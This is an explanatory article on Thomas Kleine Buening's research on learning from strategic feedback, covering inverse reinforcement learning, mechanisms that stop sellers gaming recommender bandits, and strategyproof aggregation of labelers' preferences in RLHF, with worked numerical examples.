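# Thomas Kleine Buening's work on strategic feedback in AI alignment

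## The researcher, the argument and the early work on inverse reinforcement learning

Thomas Kleine Buening is a machine-learning researcher who studies systems that learn from people with a stake in the result. People who supply a learning system's data often care what the system does, and because the data change its behavior, they have an incentive to influence it through what they supply. The system's designer has to account for that incentive when choosing how it learns.

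Kleine Buening does not appear to have set out this argument in full in any essay or interview, so readers have to reconstruct it from the papers, nearly all of which are co-authored. The closest to a general statement is a talk at the University of Chicago in December 2024. In the slides, *Strategic Interactive Decision-Making*, Kleine Buening (2024) set two aims for learning algorithms: to withstand strategic behaviour and to give people reasons to act in line with the system's goals. An algorithm can meet the first aim without meeting the second. For example, a recommender that ignores everything sellers say about their goods can't be misled by their lies, but it gives them no reason to be accurate and discards true statements along with false ones.

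The abstract of the talk, on UChicago CS's *Strategic Interactive Decision-Making* (2024) page, relates the work to strategic classification, an older field that studies people who change what an algorithm sees to get a better decision, as a loan applicant might. Kleine Buening argued that this picture is incomplete because, outside the textbook case, people and algorithms interact repeatedly in changing environments that neither side fully understands, and the people plan ahead and compete with one another.

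Kleine Buening did his doctorate at the University of Oslo with Christos Dimitrakakis from 2021 to 2024, then worked at the Alan Turing Institute and the University of Oxford, and became a postdoctoral fellow at the ETH AI Center in Zurich in 2025. The University of Zurich's *Thomas Kleine Buening* page also lists him as a postdoc in its informatics department, with Andreas Krause and Giorgia Ramponi as mentors. His stated interests are reinforcement learning, reward and preference learning, and the overlap of machine learning with game theory and mechanism design, lately applied to the fine-tuning and alignment of language models. The latest dated evidence of his ETH post is *Aligning Language Models from User Interactions* (Kleine Buening, Hübotter and colleagues, March 2026), which lists ETH Zurich as his affiliation. The paper introduces a way to train a language model on the follow-up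 messages that users send in ordinary conversations.

He has also helped to organise two workshops at the International Conference on Machine Learning (ICML). He is listed first among the seven organisers of *Models of Human Feedback for AI Alignment*, held in July 2024. In their description of the workshop, the organisers criticise current alignment methods for relying on "highly questionable assumptions about the meaning of observed human feedback", including that people decide rationally and that the population is homogeneous. Their *Call for Papers* (2024) sought work from behavioural economics and computational social choice as well as machine learning. He was also one of six organisers of the *2nd Workshop on Models of Human Feedback for AI Alignment (MoFA)* in July 2025, whose programme included a poster on mechanism design for alignment.

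### The technical vocabulary

In reinforcement learning, a system learns by trial and error which actions bring the most reward. The result is a policy, a rule for what to do in each situation. The reward function gives outcomes a numerical score that represents what someone wants. For most tasks people care about, nobody can write a good reward function by hand, so researchers try to learn one from people.

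Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) trains a model on people's comparisons of its outputs. For example, a person called a labeler might read two chatbot answers to a question about back pain and mark the better one. In *Strategyproof Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, Kleine Buening, Gan and colleagues (2025) use the common statistical model in which the labeler prefers answer A to answer B with probability exp(r_A) / (exp(r_A) + exp(r_B)), where r_A and r_B are the answers' rewards. If A's reward is one unit higher, the labeler picks A about 73% of the time. The training procedure estimates the rewards that best explain the recorded choices, then adjusts the policy to earn a high reward.

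Inverse reinforcement learning (IRL) infers a person's reward function from their behaviour. A driver who takes the slow coastal road every morning, although the motorway is open, may enjoy the view or may dislike motorways. Observing more choices between the same two roads would not show which.

A bandit is a learning problem in which the system repeatedly picks one option, called an arm, and sees only that option's result. A news site that shows each visitor one of two headlines faces a bandit problem, because it never finds out whether the visitor would have clicked on the other. Researchers measure performance by regret, the total value lost compared with always making the best choice. If readers click on one headline 10% of the time and on the other 6%, showing the weaker one to 100 visitors results in an expected regret of four clicks.

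In game theory, a Nash equilibrium is a set of strategies from which no participant gains by changing only their own. Suppose a video site promotes whichever of two channels claims the higher quality. If both are honest, the weaker channel gains by exaggerating, so honesty is not an equilibrium. If the site breaks ties by coin toss, both channels claiming the maximum is an equilibrium, because neither gains by lowering its claim alone. The claims then give the site no information about which channel is better.

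Mechanism design means choosing the rules of an interaction so that self-interested participants behave as the designer wants. The standard example is a sealed-bid auction in which the highest bidder wins but pays only the second-highest bid. Under these rules, bidders do best by bidding what the item is worth to them, whatever the others do. A bidder who values a painting at $100 gains nothing by bidding $120, since that changes the result only when a rival has bid between $100 and $120, and then the bidder overpays. Bidding $80 risks losing the painting to a rival who bids $90.

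### Four kinds of bad feedback

Feedback can mislead a system for several reasons, which call for different remedies. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) mentions labelers who are inattentive, strategic or ideologically motivated. For Kleine Buening's work, it is useful to group these cases by what the labeler is trying to do.

Labelers comparing two summaries of a debate on rent control can give bad feedback for different reasons. One misreads a sentence and picks the worse summary. If such honest errors are random, they average out over more comparisons. Another, paid by the item, saves effort by always clicking on the left-hand summary, and a platform can respond with attention checks or better pay. A malicious labeler flips answers to damage the model. Research on this kind of corruption usually assumes that an attacker controls a limited fraction of the data, and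 looks for estimates that stay accurate anyway.

The strategic labeler wants the finished model to take a particular position on rent control and reports whatever preferences move it that way. They may exaggerate a mild preference, or invent one on a point they do not care about to gain weight on one they do. Kleine Buening and colleagues distinguish this case from adversarial corruption by its motive and by the tools it calls for. A strategic labeler will tell the truth if doing so serves their goal, so a designer can change their behaviour by changing the rules, which does not work against someone intent on damage. Ideology alone does not make a labeler strategic, since a committed opponent of rent control who honestly marks the summary they prefer is supplying the data the designer asked for.

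### The learner who commits first

The two IRL papers came before most of the work on strategic behaviour, and nobody in them tries to deceive the learner. They still belong to the same line of thought because the learner's choices shape the data it receives.

In *Interactive Inverse Reinforcement Learning for Cooperative Games* (2022), Kleine Buening (spelled Büning on the early papers), George and Dimitrakakis study a learner and a human who act together in one environment and share a reward function that only the human knows. In their running example, the human wants to reach a target in a maze, and the learner can unlock doors but does not know where the target is.

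The interaction runs in episodes. At the start of each one, the learner commits to a policy, which in the maze means fixing which doors it will open in which situations. The human sees this policy and chooses the best response to it, which makes the interaction a Stackelberg game. The learner then observes either the human's entire policy or just the path that the two of them took. By choosing its policy, the learner in effect designs the maze the human walks through. It can change how actions lead to outcomes, but not what the outcomes are worth.

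The human's response yields a set of inequalities. If the human responds optimally, the action chosen in each situation must be worth at least as much as any alternative, counting later rewards. A candidate reward function is feasible only if it satisfies all of these inequalities, and each new episode adds more.

Suppose an episode ends at the first prize, and each step of delay multiplies a prize's value by 0.9, the discount used in the paper's experiments. The learner builds a maze in which the left prize is two steps further away than the right one, and the human goes left. The left prize must then be worth at least 1/0.81 (about 1.23) times as much as the right one. In the next episode, the learner increases the difference to four steps and the human goes right, so the ratio is at most about 1.52, a limit the learner could not have found by repeating the first maze.

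The learner cannot fully determine the human's reward function, however much behaviour it observes. Doubling every reward, or adding the same constant to all of them, leaves the best behaviour unchanged, so the learner can at most recover the reward function up to such changes. A constant reward function is also consistent with everything the human does, because it makes all behaviour equally good.

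The main theorem concerns how close one episode can come to this limit. If the human responds optimally and the learner's policies can produce any environment dynamics, then there is a policy for which the optimal response fits only the true reward function and its rescalings. Kleine Büning and colleagues restate the result for ordinary IRL, showing that for any reward function there is an environment in which optimal behaviour identifies it. However, the ideal environment depends on the reward function the learner is looking for. The learner can still use the result to check a guess, since one episode is enough to verify whether a candidate is equivalent to the true reward function. The researchers call the assumption of complete control over the environment very strong, and they note that a learner can often cooperate perfectly without identifying the reward function exactly.

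Their algorithm needs less control. After each episode it picks a reward function at random from those still feasible, commits to the policy that would be optimal for it, and adds the inequalities from the human's response. They prove that average regret falls to zero if every wrong reward function that would lead to poor cooperation also gives a wrong prediction of the human's response.

The paper models human mistakes with Boltzmann rationality, in which people are exponentially more likely to choose better actions. A parameter β sets how reliable the person is. At zero they act at random, and as β grows they get closer to always choosing the best action. With β at 10, a person choosing between two actions whose values differ by 0.1 takes the better one about 73% of the time. The learner estimates β together with the rewards. In the terms used above, this model covers honest error and perhaps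 some low effort, but not deliberate mistakes.

The experiments used simulated humans. In one environment, the human and the learner steered a cart around a 7-by-7 grid with three prizes worth 1, 2 and 3, and the learner unlocked two doors at each step. The other environments were randomly generated problems with 200 states. Within a few episodes, the interactive learner had much lower regret per episode than a standard IRL method that saw only the response to the first policy. With error-prone humans, further paths through the same environment improved the estimate, but paths through new environments improved it much more.

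All of this assumes that the human pursues the reward they share with the learner in every episode. Someone who wanted the learner to overrate the left-hand prize could walk to it no matter how long the detour, and each trip would add a false inequality. The later papers study sellers and labelers with this kind of motive.

### Choosing where the expert demonstrates

In *Environment Design for Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Kleine Buening, Villin and Dimitrakakis (2024) drop the joint task but still let the learner design the environment. An expert demonstrates a task, and before each round the learner selects the environment from a given set. This might mean moving an obstacle, or asking a driver to repeat a trip at night. Demonstrations take human time, so the learner has a fixed number of rounds.

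The learner keeps a probability distribution over possible reward functions. For any environment and policy, it can compute the expected loss, which is how much worse the policy does than the best policy for the true reward, averaged over this distribution. It finds the policy with the smallest expected loss in each environment, then picks the environment where that smallest loss is largest.

Suppose the goal is equally likely to be on the left or on the right, and reaching it is worth 1. In a maze where a person can reach either side but not both, any policy fails half the time, so the expected loss is 0.5. If a single corridor passes both places, the loss is near zero, and a demonstration there would teach little that matters. The loss is also zero in a maze where walls seal off both sides, because even the best policy achieves nothing. The rule therefore avoids impossible tasks, unlike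 a search for the hardest environment. Kleine Buening and colleagues prove that if the largest loss reaches zero, the learner's average estimate of the reward function produces optimal behaviour in every environment in the set.

Combining demonstrations from environments with different dynamics is straightforward in the Bayesian version. For each candidate reward function, the learner multiplies the probabilities of the demonstrations, each computed for the environment where it took place. If two candidates start at 50% each and a new demonstration is four times as probable under one of them, that candidate rises to 80%. The multiplication is valid because the expert pursues the same reward each time and does not adjust the demonstration to influence what the learner will conclude.

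ED-AIRL, the version for larger problems, adapts adversarial IRL (AIRL), an existing method that trains a reward network by pitting it against a policy that imitates the expert. ED-AIRL fits one reward function to all the environments, with a separate correction term for each. It also estimates a separate reward function from each environment's demonstrations and uses the spread of those estimates as a stand-in for the probability distribution.

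One experiment tested whether the learner could recover the true rewards in a maze with three goal squares and strips of lava. After three rounds, with two demonstrations in each chosen maze, the Bayesian version had located all three goals and most of the lava. When the learner saw demonstrations in only one fixed maze, it found only the nearest goal, because the expert never had a reason to visit the others. Randomly generated mazes also failed to reveal all the goals, and some were unsolvable.

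Further experiments tested whether the learned rewards still worked when the environment changed. The tasks were a continuous maze and three simulated bodies, Hopper, HalfCheetah and Swimmer, whose physics the authors altered. Each method received 50 demonstrations. The authors then trained a new policy on the learned reward and scored it in ten test environments from which the learner had received no demonstrations. In the scores below, 0 is a random policy and 100 is the expert, and the margins are standard errors.

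| Task | Environments chosen by ED-AIRL | Environments chosen at random | One environment (AIRL) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Continuous maze | 71 ± 2 | 53 ± 12 | 52 ± 7 |
| Hopper | 52 ± 4 | 56 ± 4 | 34 ± 4 |
| HalfCheetah | 35 ± 13 | 40 ± 11 | 16 ± 7 |
| Swimmer | 69 ± 12 | 53 ± 5 | 44 ± 8 |

ED-AIRL beat the single-environment method on every task. In Hopper and HalfCheetah, choosing environments at random did about as well as ED-AIRL, so the gain there seems to come from variety alone. In the maze, random variety added almost nothing, so the gain came from careful selection, as it probably did in Swimmer. But in Swimmer, copying the expert's actions scored 130, well above any of the reward-learning methods.

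In the continuous maze, ED-AIRL's score on the environments available for demonstrations levelled off at around 65% of expert performance after 25 demonstrations, while AIRL barely improved with more data. The computation required grows with the square of the number of rounds, since the learner must train new policies to evaluate each candidate environment against every earlier estimate.

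## Sellers who game a recommender: the two bandit papers

Kleine Buening wrote the next two papers with Aadirupa Saha, Christos Dimitrakakis and Haifeng Xu. In both, the arms of the bandit are now sellers or content providers, such as Airbnb hosts and YouTube channels, who supply the data and want a platform to show their item as often as possible. Neither paper involves labelers or anyone else who judges an AI system's outputs. The platform uses no payments or fines, so it can influence sellers only by choosing whether to show their items.

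### The strategic click-bandit

*Bandits Meet Mechanism Design to Combat Clickbait in Online Recommendation* (Kleine Buening, Saha and colleagues, 2024) studies sellers who write their own headlines and pick their own thumbnails, so they can control how often users click but not how satisfied users are afterwards. In the paper's model, the strategic click-bandit, each arm has a fixed quality m between 0 and 1, which is the average reward the platform observes after a click. Each arm also chooses a click-rate s between 0 and 1.

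The platform first announces its algorithm, and each seller then sets its item's click-rate once, before the rounds begin. In each round the platform shows one item, and the user clicks with probability s. A click is worth 1 to the seller whatever the user thinks of the item. The platform initially knows neither s nor m, and it learns about quality only from users who click.

In the authors' running example, showing an item is worth u = sm − 5(s − m)² to the platform. The first term rewards clicks on good items, and the second penalises a click-rate out of line with the quality. For a given m, the value peaks at s = 1.1m, so the platform tolerates a little salesmanship. It wants an item of quality 0.8 to have a click-rate of 0.88, which gives a value of 0.672. The seller would rather have a click-rate of 1, where the value drops to 0.6. The platform then loses 0.072 every time it shows the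 item. (The authors put this loss at 0.1 or more, but their formula gives 0.072, and the argument needs only a loss above zero.)

Knowing every item's quality does not solve the platform's problem. If the platform uses this knowledge to always show the best item, that item's seller has no reason to keep s low and sets it to 1. Over 50,000 rounds the platform loses 3,600, and the loss grows in proportion to the number of rounds.

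A platform that also knows the click-rates could show whichever item has the highest u. The best seller would then have to lower its click-rate only if a rival were close enough in quality. If the second-best item has a quality of 0.7, it can give the platform a u of at most about 0.51, so the best seller can still choose s = 1 and win every round. If the rival's quality were 0.79, it could give the platform 0.655, and the best seller would have to lower its click-rate to about 0.94 to keep winning. The platform would still lose about 0.017 per round. Kleine Buening and colleagues prove that regret grows linearly in every equilibrium under both rules, provided one item is strictly the best and the platform prefers a click-rate below 1.

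### Screening out clickbait

Their remedy, UCB-S ("UCB with Screening"), commits the platform to punishing arms with the wrong click-rate. It tracks each arm's average click-rate and average quality, each with a margin of error of √(2 log T / n), where T is the total number of rounds and n is the number of observations behind the average. In each round it shows the arm with the highest optimistic estimate of quality, which is the average plus the margin. Many bandit algorithms use such estimates to make sure they try uncertain options.

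UCB-S screens arms after each click. The plausible range for an arm's quality implies a range of acceptable click-rates. If the plausible range for the arm's actual click-rate lies entirely outside the acceptable range, UCB-S removes the arm permanently. If it removes every arm, it chooses among all of them at random for the remaining rounds.

If the observed averages match the true values, the seller with quality 0.8 and a click-rate of 1 has margins of about 0.15 after 1,000 showings. The data are still compatible with good behaviour. After about 6,600 showings the margins are 0.057. The click-rate must then be at least 0.943, the most the quality estimate allows, and UCB-S removes the arm. The seller may lose more than 40,000 further showings as a result. A click-rate of 0.90 would be safe, because telling it apart from 0.88 would take over 200,000 showings.

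Sellers can exploit this slack, so they do not behave exactly as the platform wants. With K arms, each of the best is shown at least T/K times in expectation, which narrows the margins and keeps its click-rate within about √(K/T) of the target in equilibrium. Weaker arms can stray further, by an amount proportional to how far their quality falls short of the best. UCB-S shows them too rarely to estimate their click-rates precisely, but their exaggeration does little harm because so few users see them. Showing them more often would make them more honest but would make the recommendations worse.

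UCB-S has regret of order √(KT), up to logarithmic factors, in every Nash equilibrium. Quadrupling the number of rounds therefore roughly doubles the regret, and the average loss per round shrinks towards zero. Kleine Buening and colleagues also prove that no mechanism can guarantee a better order. Their proof uses the case u = sm, where the platform and sellers both want as many clicks as possible, so the difficulty is learning which item is best. Ordinary bandits have the same √(KT) limit, so dealing with strategic sellers adds little to the worst-case rate.

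The paper then reports a simulation of four sellers with qualities of 0.75, 0.725, 0.7 and 0.675. Each seller started with a click-rate of 1 and, after each epoch of 50,000 rounds, adjusted it in the direction that seemed to bring more clicks, rather than calculating an equilibrium. The simulation ran for 20 epochs, and the results are averages over 10 runs.

Under the standard UCB algorithm, which has no screening, click-rates stayed close to 1 and regret stayed high. UCB-S did even worse at first, because it removed the exaggerating sellers and then chose at random. The sellers then lowered their click-rates, and its regret fell substantially. The best seller came close to its target of 0.825, while the weaker ones stayed further above theirs, as the theory predicts. A real platform would have to accept high regret early on, while sellers learned that exaggerating would get them removed.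 The paper leaves open whether the method would still work if sellers could change their click-rates between rounds.

### False descriptions and the grim trigger

Later in 2024, *Strategic Linear Contextual Bandits*, by Kleine Buening, Saha and colleagues, considered sellers who can tell a new lie in every round. Before the platform chooses an item, every seller reports d numbers that describe how its item suits the current user. The expected reward is a weighted sum of the true numbers, with the same weights for all sellers. False reports change which item the platform picks, but not the reward from that item. For example, a hotel beside a motorway can advertise quiet rooms, but its guests will still rate it on how well they sleep.

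If the platform trusts the reports, the only equilibrium is for every seller to send the most attractive numbers possible, so the platform in effect picks at random. Its regret grows linearly unless random choice happens to work well. This is true even when the platform knows the weights. It is also true of LinUCB, a standard algorithm for this kind of problem, and of an algorithm designed to resist corrupted data, whose guarantee requires the total corruption to be limited.

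The proposed solution borrows the grim trigger from the theory of repeated games, where a player cooperates until the other side defects and then never cooperates again. The simpler version, the Greedy Grim Trigger Mechanism (GGTM), assumes that the platform knows the weights. Each seller's report then promises a certain reward, and the platform shows the item with the highest promised reward. Over the n rounds in which it has shown a seller's item, the platform compares the total reward promised with the total received. If the promised total is higher by more than 2√(n log T), the platform permanently removes the seller.

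With 10,000 rounds, a seller who delivers 0.5 can expect removal after about 410 showings if they promise 0.8, but will probably never exceed the allowance if they promise 0.55.

The allowance also limits how many rounds a seller can win by lying. The analysis assumes that any item that isn't the best for a user is worse than the best by at least some fixed amount. To win such a round from an honest rival, a seller must exaggerate by at least that much. A seller's total exaggeration can reach only the order of √T, up to logarithmic factors, before removal, so the number of rounds won this way has the same limit. An honest seller will almost certainly never be removed and loses few rounds to liars, so honesty is close to the best choice.

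The test works because the platform sees a result that the seller cannot falsify. When a labeler misreports which of two answers they prefer, there is no such later result to check the report against.

### When the platform does not know the weights

When the platform does not know the weights, it cannot directly calculate the reward that a seller's report implies. It has to estimate the weights from past reports and rewards, and false reports distort the estimate. The Optimistic Grim Trigger Mechanism (OptGTM) therefore keeps a separate estimate for each seller, based only on that seller's reports and results, so colluding sellers cannot distort the estimate that the platform uses to judge someone else.

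OptGTM uses an optimistic estimate of the reward implied by each report when choosing an item, but its removal test favors the seller. It adds up pessimistic estimates of the implied rewards and removes the seller only if the total exceeds an optimistic estimate of what the seller delivered. The test uses the predictions OptGTM made at the time of each showing. Recalculating them with the latest estimate would make exaggerated reports harder to detect, because the fitting procedure picks the weights that make past reports agree as closely as possible with past rewards.

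OptGTM can do all this without learning the true weights. Suppose a hotel doubles its quietness score in every report. The platform's estimate of the quietness weight for that hotel will settle at about half the true value, so the platform will still predict accurately and choose well. To win rounds it does not deserve, the hotel must make the platform expect more than guests will experience, and the grim trigger measures that difference.

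The table gives the guarantees for K sellers, d features and T rounds, leaving out constants and logarithms.

| Mechanism | Most a seller can gain by lying if the others are honest | Regret if all sellers are honest | Regret in every equilibrium |
|---|---|---|---|
| GGTM (weights known) | √T showings | 1/T | K²√(KT) |
| OptGTM (weights unknown) | d√(KT) showings | d√(KT) | dK²√(KT) |

The best possible regret in the ordinary problem with honest arms is of order d√T. OptGTM has an extra factor of √K when arms are honest because it keeps separate estimates instead of pooling the data.

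The larger K² factor comes from rounds in which the best seller for the user is no longer available. In the proof for GGTM, any seller could be honest and lose only about √(KT) of the rounds in which its item is best, so each must do at least that well in equilibrium. One seller's surplus is then at most the combined losses of the others, about K√(KT) rounds. This also limits how many of its own best rounds a seller would be willing to give up through early removal. Summing this limit over the K sellers gives K²√(KT).

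Kleine Buening and colleagues think the K² factor is an artefact of the proof and conjecture that the true rate for unknown weights is d√(KT). With five sellers, five features and 10,000 rounds, dK²√(KT) is about 28,000, although the paper's assumptions already limit total regret to the number of rounds. Even ignoring constants and logarithms, the bound improves on that limit only after about 78,000 rounds.

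The evidence at smaller scales comes from a simulation of that size, with 20 epochs of 10,000 rounds, averaged over 10 runs. This time the sellers started out honest and adjusted their reported features after each epoch to win more showings. LinUCB had lower regret than OptGTM in the first epoch because it can pool all the sellers' data. As the sellers learned to game it, LinUCB became almost as bad as choosing at random, while OptGTM's regret stayed roughly level. Sellers still falsified their features under OptGTM, but this had little effect on which items it chose. The theory allows sellers to tailor their lies to each user, but the experiment did not test this because each seller kept the same false description for a whole epoch.

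### Limits and later mechanisms

Honesty is only an approximate equilibrium under either mechanism. An exact one is possible if the platform knows the weights and sees rewards without noise. It can then remove a seller at the first false promise and choose at random among the remaining sellers in the last K + 1 rounds. A lie wins at most one extra showing, while an honest seller can expect more than one showing in those final rounds. The method is therefore strategyproof, meaning that no seller can gain by misreporting, whatever the others report. With noisy rewards, the platform can't distinguish a single lie from bad luck. The authors conjecture that no algorithm can then combine exact honesty with regret that grows more slowly than the number of rounds.

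A more serious limit is the assumption that sellers never make themselves look worse than they are. The paper calls this intuitive but also gives a counterexample. One item is worth 0 and 1 in alternate rounds, and its rival is always worth 1/4. If the first seller always reports 1/2, it wins every round, although it is the better choice only half the time. Its average reward matches its reports, so the grim trigger never removes it. If each reward is either 0 or 1, the data look exactly like those from an honest seller worth 1/2. The platform loses 1/4 every second round and cannot detect it. A real seller whose product is perfect for some customers and useless for others could do the same by describing it as fairly good for everyone.

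Li and Zhong (2026), in *MESHA*, criticise a different assumption, saying that OptGTM's guarantee requires a seller's reported average to match the true one. They seem to misread the proof, which applies the lemma they cite only to honest sellers. The limit on exaggeration holds for any reports.

Other researchers have tried to avoid the extra regret that comes with separate estimates. *COBRA*, by Verma, Saha and colleagues (2025), judges each seller by an estimate based on all the other sellers' data. They report regret of order d√T + √(KT) in every equilibrium, up to logarithms, which removes the K² factor. However, each seller's evaluation then depends on the other sellers' reports, which OptGTM's separate estimates are meant to prevent. According to Li and Zhong, a key assumption behind COBRA's guarantee fails when several sellers manipulate their data at once.

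Li and Zhong apply the grim trigger to a different task, choosing the best job candidate after a fixed number of interviews. Their method interviews the remaining candidates equally often in each stage and removes those whose results fall too far short of their claims. The best existing methods use the reported features to decide whom to interview, which lets weaker candidates coordinate their reports so that the strongest one never gets an interview. Equal interviews prevent this, but a grim trigger alone would not, since the weaker candidates can pass its test.

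## Labelers who misreport their preferences in RLHF

The threat of removal restrains sellers but not labelers, because the system cannot check labelers' reports. The designer can still change how the system combines labelers' answers so that lying no longer helps them. In *Strategyproof Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, Kleine Buening and colleagues study how far this approach can remove the incentive to lie. They posted a preprint with the model and proofs in March 2025, and the final version appeared at the NeurIPS conference later that year.

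### The model

Each of k labelers receives a fixed set of n comparisons, and the system cannot collect more. Every answer has d known features, such as its length or the number of sources it cites. Each labeler has private weights for these features, and their reward for an answer is the weighted sum. Their utility from a policy is the average reward of the answers it gives. The designer wants to maximise social welfare, which is the average of the labelers' true utilities. The paper assumes that the labelers represent the population the system will serve. Unlike several earlier proposals, the method involves no payments.

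A dishonest labeler picks a false set of weights and answers every comparison as someone with those weights would. A method is strategyproof if no false weights give a labeler a higher expected utility than the true ones, whatever data the other labelers supply. It is approximately strategyproof if the gain from lying is at most a small amount ε.

Labelers in this model choose weights, not individual answers. The authors say that letting people flip answers one by one would make manipulation hard to distinguish from correcting random errors. As a result of this choice, a labeler can exaggerate without meaning to. If someone's reward is 0.1 higher for the shorter of two answers, the standard model of comparisons predicts that they will pick it only about 52% of the time. If a careful person picks it every time, the system infers that they care a great deal about length.

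### How one labeler changes the result

The preprint gives an example with two labelers and two answers. Suppose the first feature measures how plainly an answer is written and the second how well it cites sources. Answer a has the features (1/2, 1/2) and answer b has (3/4, 0). Labeler 1 cares only about plain writing, with weights (1, 0), and labeler 2 cares only about sources, with weights (0, 1). Labeler 1 pretends to dislike sources by reporting weights (1, −1).

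| | Answer a | Answer b |
|---|---|---|
| Labeler 1's true reward | 0.5 | 0.75 |
| Labeler 2's true reward | 0.5 | 0 |
| True average | 0.5 | 0.375 |
| Labeler 1's reported reward | 0 | 0.75 |
| Average the system calculates after the lie | 0.25 | 0.375 |

If both labelers are honest, a system that maximises average reward picks answer a. If labeler 1 lies, the system picks b, and labeler 1 gains 0.25 while social welfare falls from 0.5 to 0.375. The lie is hard to spot in the data because it raises the chance that labeler 1 picks b over a from about 56% to 68%.

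The example shows that a labeler can manipulate Pessimistic Social Welfare, an existing method for labelers who disagree, by misreporting their preferences. A similar example works against MaxMin-RLHF, which is designed to make the worst-off labeler as well off as possible. If labeler 2's weights are (1/2, 1/2), that method also picks a when both labelers are honest. If labeler 1 instead reports (1, −1), they appear to get nothing from a, so the method switches to b, which appears better for them.

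A single liar can also make the outcome almost worthless. Suppose ten labelers each give accuracy a weight of 0.1, and an eleventh cares only about some other feature. Answer a is accurate. Answer b has a trace of what the eleventh labeler wants and a lot of a third feature that nobody cares about. If the eleventh claims to give this third feature a weight of 1, that is just enough to outweigh the other ten, and the system picks b, which gives the liar very little and everyone else nothing.

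Kleine Buening and colleagues conclude in the preprint that social welfare can fall by almost the largest possible reward, which is 1 in this example. But their proof uses the sum of the labelers' utilities, while they define social welfare as the average. With averages, welfare falls from about 0.09 to nearly zero, so the proof overstates the absolute loss by a factor of k, the number of labelers. Welfare as a fraction of the best possible still goes to zero, which is enough to support the final abstract's claim that one labeler can cause "arbitrarily large misalignment".

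The damage one liar can do depends on the size of the group. If the system limits reported weights to the same range as true ones, a single report can change the total by at most twice the largest reward. One liar among k labelers can then lower average welfare by at most 2/k times that reward. (This calculation is not in the paper.) A lone liar among a thousand labelers can therefore do little damage to average welfare, though many liars at once could do more.

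### The price of full honesty

The designer could insist on a strategyproof method, but a classic result about voting shows how restrictive this requirement can be. The Gibbard–Satterthwaite theorem, from the 1970s, applies to rules that pick one winner from the voters' rankings. If at least three candidates can win and no voter can ever gain by misreporting, the rule must be a dictatorship, which always elects the favourite of one particular voter.

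Kleine Buening and colleagues turn any election of this kind into an RLHF problem by treating each candidate as an answer and each voter as a labeler. A strategyproof RLHF method would then give a strategyproof voting rule, so by the theorem it must either always follow one labeler or always choose between the same two answers. A later theorem by Gibbard extends the argument to methods that use chance. To be strategyproof, these methods must choose at random among rules of these two kinds.

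Suppose each of ten labelers has a different favourite answer, worth 1 to them and almost nothing to the others, and a compromise answer is worth 0.99 to everyone. Following one labeler, whether fixed or drawn at random, gives an average of about 0.1, because the compromise is nobody's first choice. A method limited to two fixed answers does no better when neither is the compromise. With k labelers, a strategyproof method therefore achieves only 1/k of the best possible welfare in the worst case. Collecting more comparisons does not improve this limit, since it holds even if the system knows every reported weight exactly.

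The limit describes the worst case. When labelers agree, letting one of them dictate the policy does no harm. The limit also couldn't be much lower. If utilities are never negative, following a randomly chosen labeler achieves at least 1/k of the optimum on average, because that labeler gets at least as much utility as the best policy would have given them.

*Beyond RLHF and NLHF* (2025) also does not require strict strategyproofness, citing the paper for the point that it is usually too restrictive. It instead proves a limit on how much a group can gain by misreporting, where a group's utility is the probability that the policy assigns to the group's favourite answer.

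### Using the median

To avoid the 1/k limit, Kleine Buening and colleagues restrict the kind of problem and let labelers gain slightly from lying. Their algorithm, Pessimistic Median of MLEs, replaces the average with a median. An MLE, or maximum likelihood estimate, is the set of weights that makes a labeler's recorded answers most probable.

The algorithm computes this estimate for each labeler separately. It then builds a confidence set around the estimate, containing all the weights that fit the labeler's choices reasonably well. The set shrinks in proportion to 1/√n and is wider for features on which the compared answers hardly differed.

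Next, the algorithm picks one candidate set of weights from each labeler's confidence set and takes the median for each feature. Doing this for every possible combination gives a set of possible medians. The algorithm then scores each policy by the lowest welfare that any of these medians implies, and returns the policy with the highest score. "Pessimistic" refers to this worst-case scoring. The bandit algorithms could be optimistic because showing an item again would correct a mistake, but here the data are fixed.

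Suppose the system can set a single feature anywhere from −1 to 1, and the possible medians run from −0.02 to 0.08. Raising the feature might do harm if the median is negative, and lowering it might do harm if the median is positive, so the algorithm leaves it at zero. If every possible median were positive, the algorithm would set the feature to 1.

Taking the median of the labelers' weights instead of the mean removes the incentive to exaggerate. Suppose the feature is how strongly a chatbot urges people with back pain to see a doctor, and three labelers give it weights of 0.9, −0.1 and −0.2. The mean is 0.2, which favours the feature, while the median is −0.1, which opposes it. Under the mean, the second labeler can reverse the decision by reporting −1 instead of −0.1, which moves the mean to −0.1. Under the median, the second labeler already has the result they want. The first labeler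 does not, but even a report of 100 would leave the median at −0.1.

This protection lowers social welfare here. The mean of the true weights is 0.2, so setting the feature to 1 would give a social welfare of 0.2, but the median rule sets it to −1, which gives −0.2. The rule does not account for labeler 1 caring far more than the other two.

### When features can be set independently

With several features, the argument assumes that the average feature values the system can achieve form a hyperrectangle, a box in d dimensions. The system can then set each feature anywhere in its range without limiting its choices for the others. The best policy for any weights therefore sets every feature with a positive weight to its maximum and every feature with a negative weight to its minimum. Only the signs of the medians matter, so the system in effect holds a separate majority vote on each feature.

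If the system had the exact reported weights, honesty would be each labeler's best strategy. A labeler gains nothing by misreporting their view of a feature when the majority already agrees with them. If the majority disagrees, exaggerating their view does not move the median across zero, and reporting the opposite view can only help their opponents.

The assumption rules out the elections used to prove the 1/k limit, in which choosing one answer meant giving up the others. It also rules out the first example, where plainer writing came at the expense of sources. With those two answers, even the median rewards lying. Take three labelers with weights (2, 0.6), (1, 1) and (0.5, 0). The medians are 1 and 0.6, which give a score of 0.8 for answer a and 0.75 for b, so the system picks a. Labeler 1 prefers b, and by reporting (2, 0) they lower the second median to zero. The system then picks b,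 and labeler 1's reward rises from 1.3 to 1.5. (This example is not in the paper.)

Real answers often involve such trade-offs. For example, a chatbot's reply to a tax question cannot be very short and also cover every exception. The assumption may be reasonable for tone and layout, but it seems unlikely to hold for all the features people care about.

### What the guarantees promise

The first guarantee limits how much a labeler can gain by lying. With high probability, labeler i's gain is at most proportional to κ_i√(d/n), ignoring logarithmic factors. Here κ_i depends on coverage, which is how much the labeler's comparisons reveal about the policies the system might choose. Quadrupling the number of comparisons, n, halves the limit.

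Labelers can still gain something by misreporting because the system might infer an honest labeler's preferences incorrectly. If someone's true weight on a feature is 0.03, their honest answers may not show whether they like it at all, and claiming a weight of 1 would make that clear. But they gain little because they barely care about the feature. Someone with a weight of 0.9 has more at stake, but with enough data the system infers their preference correctly even if they answer honestly.

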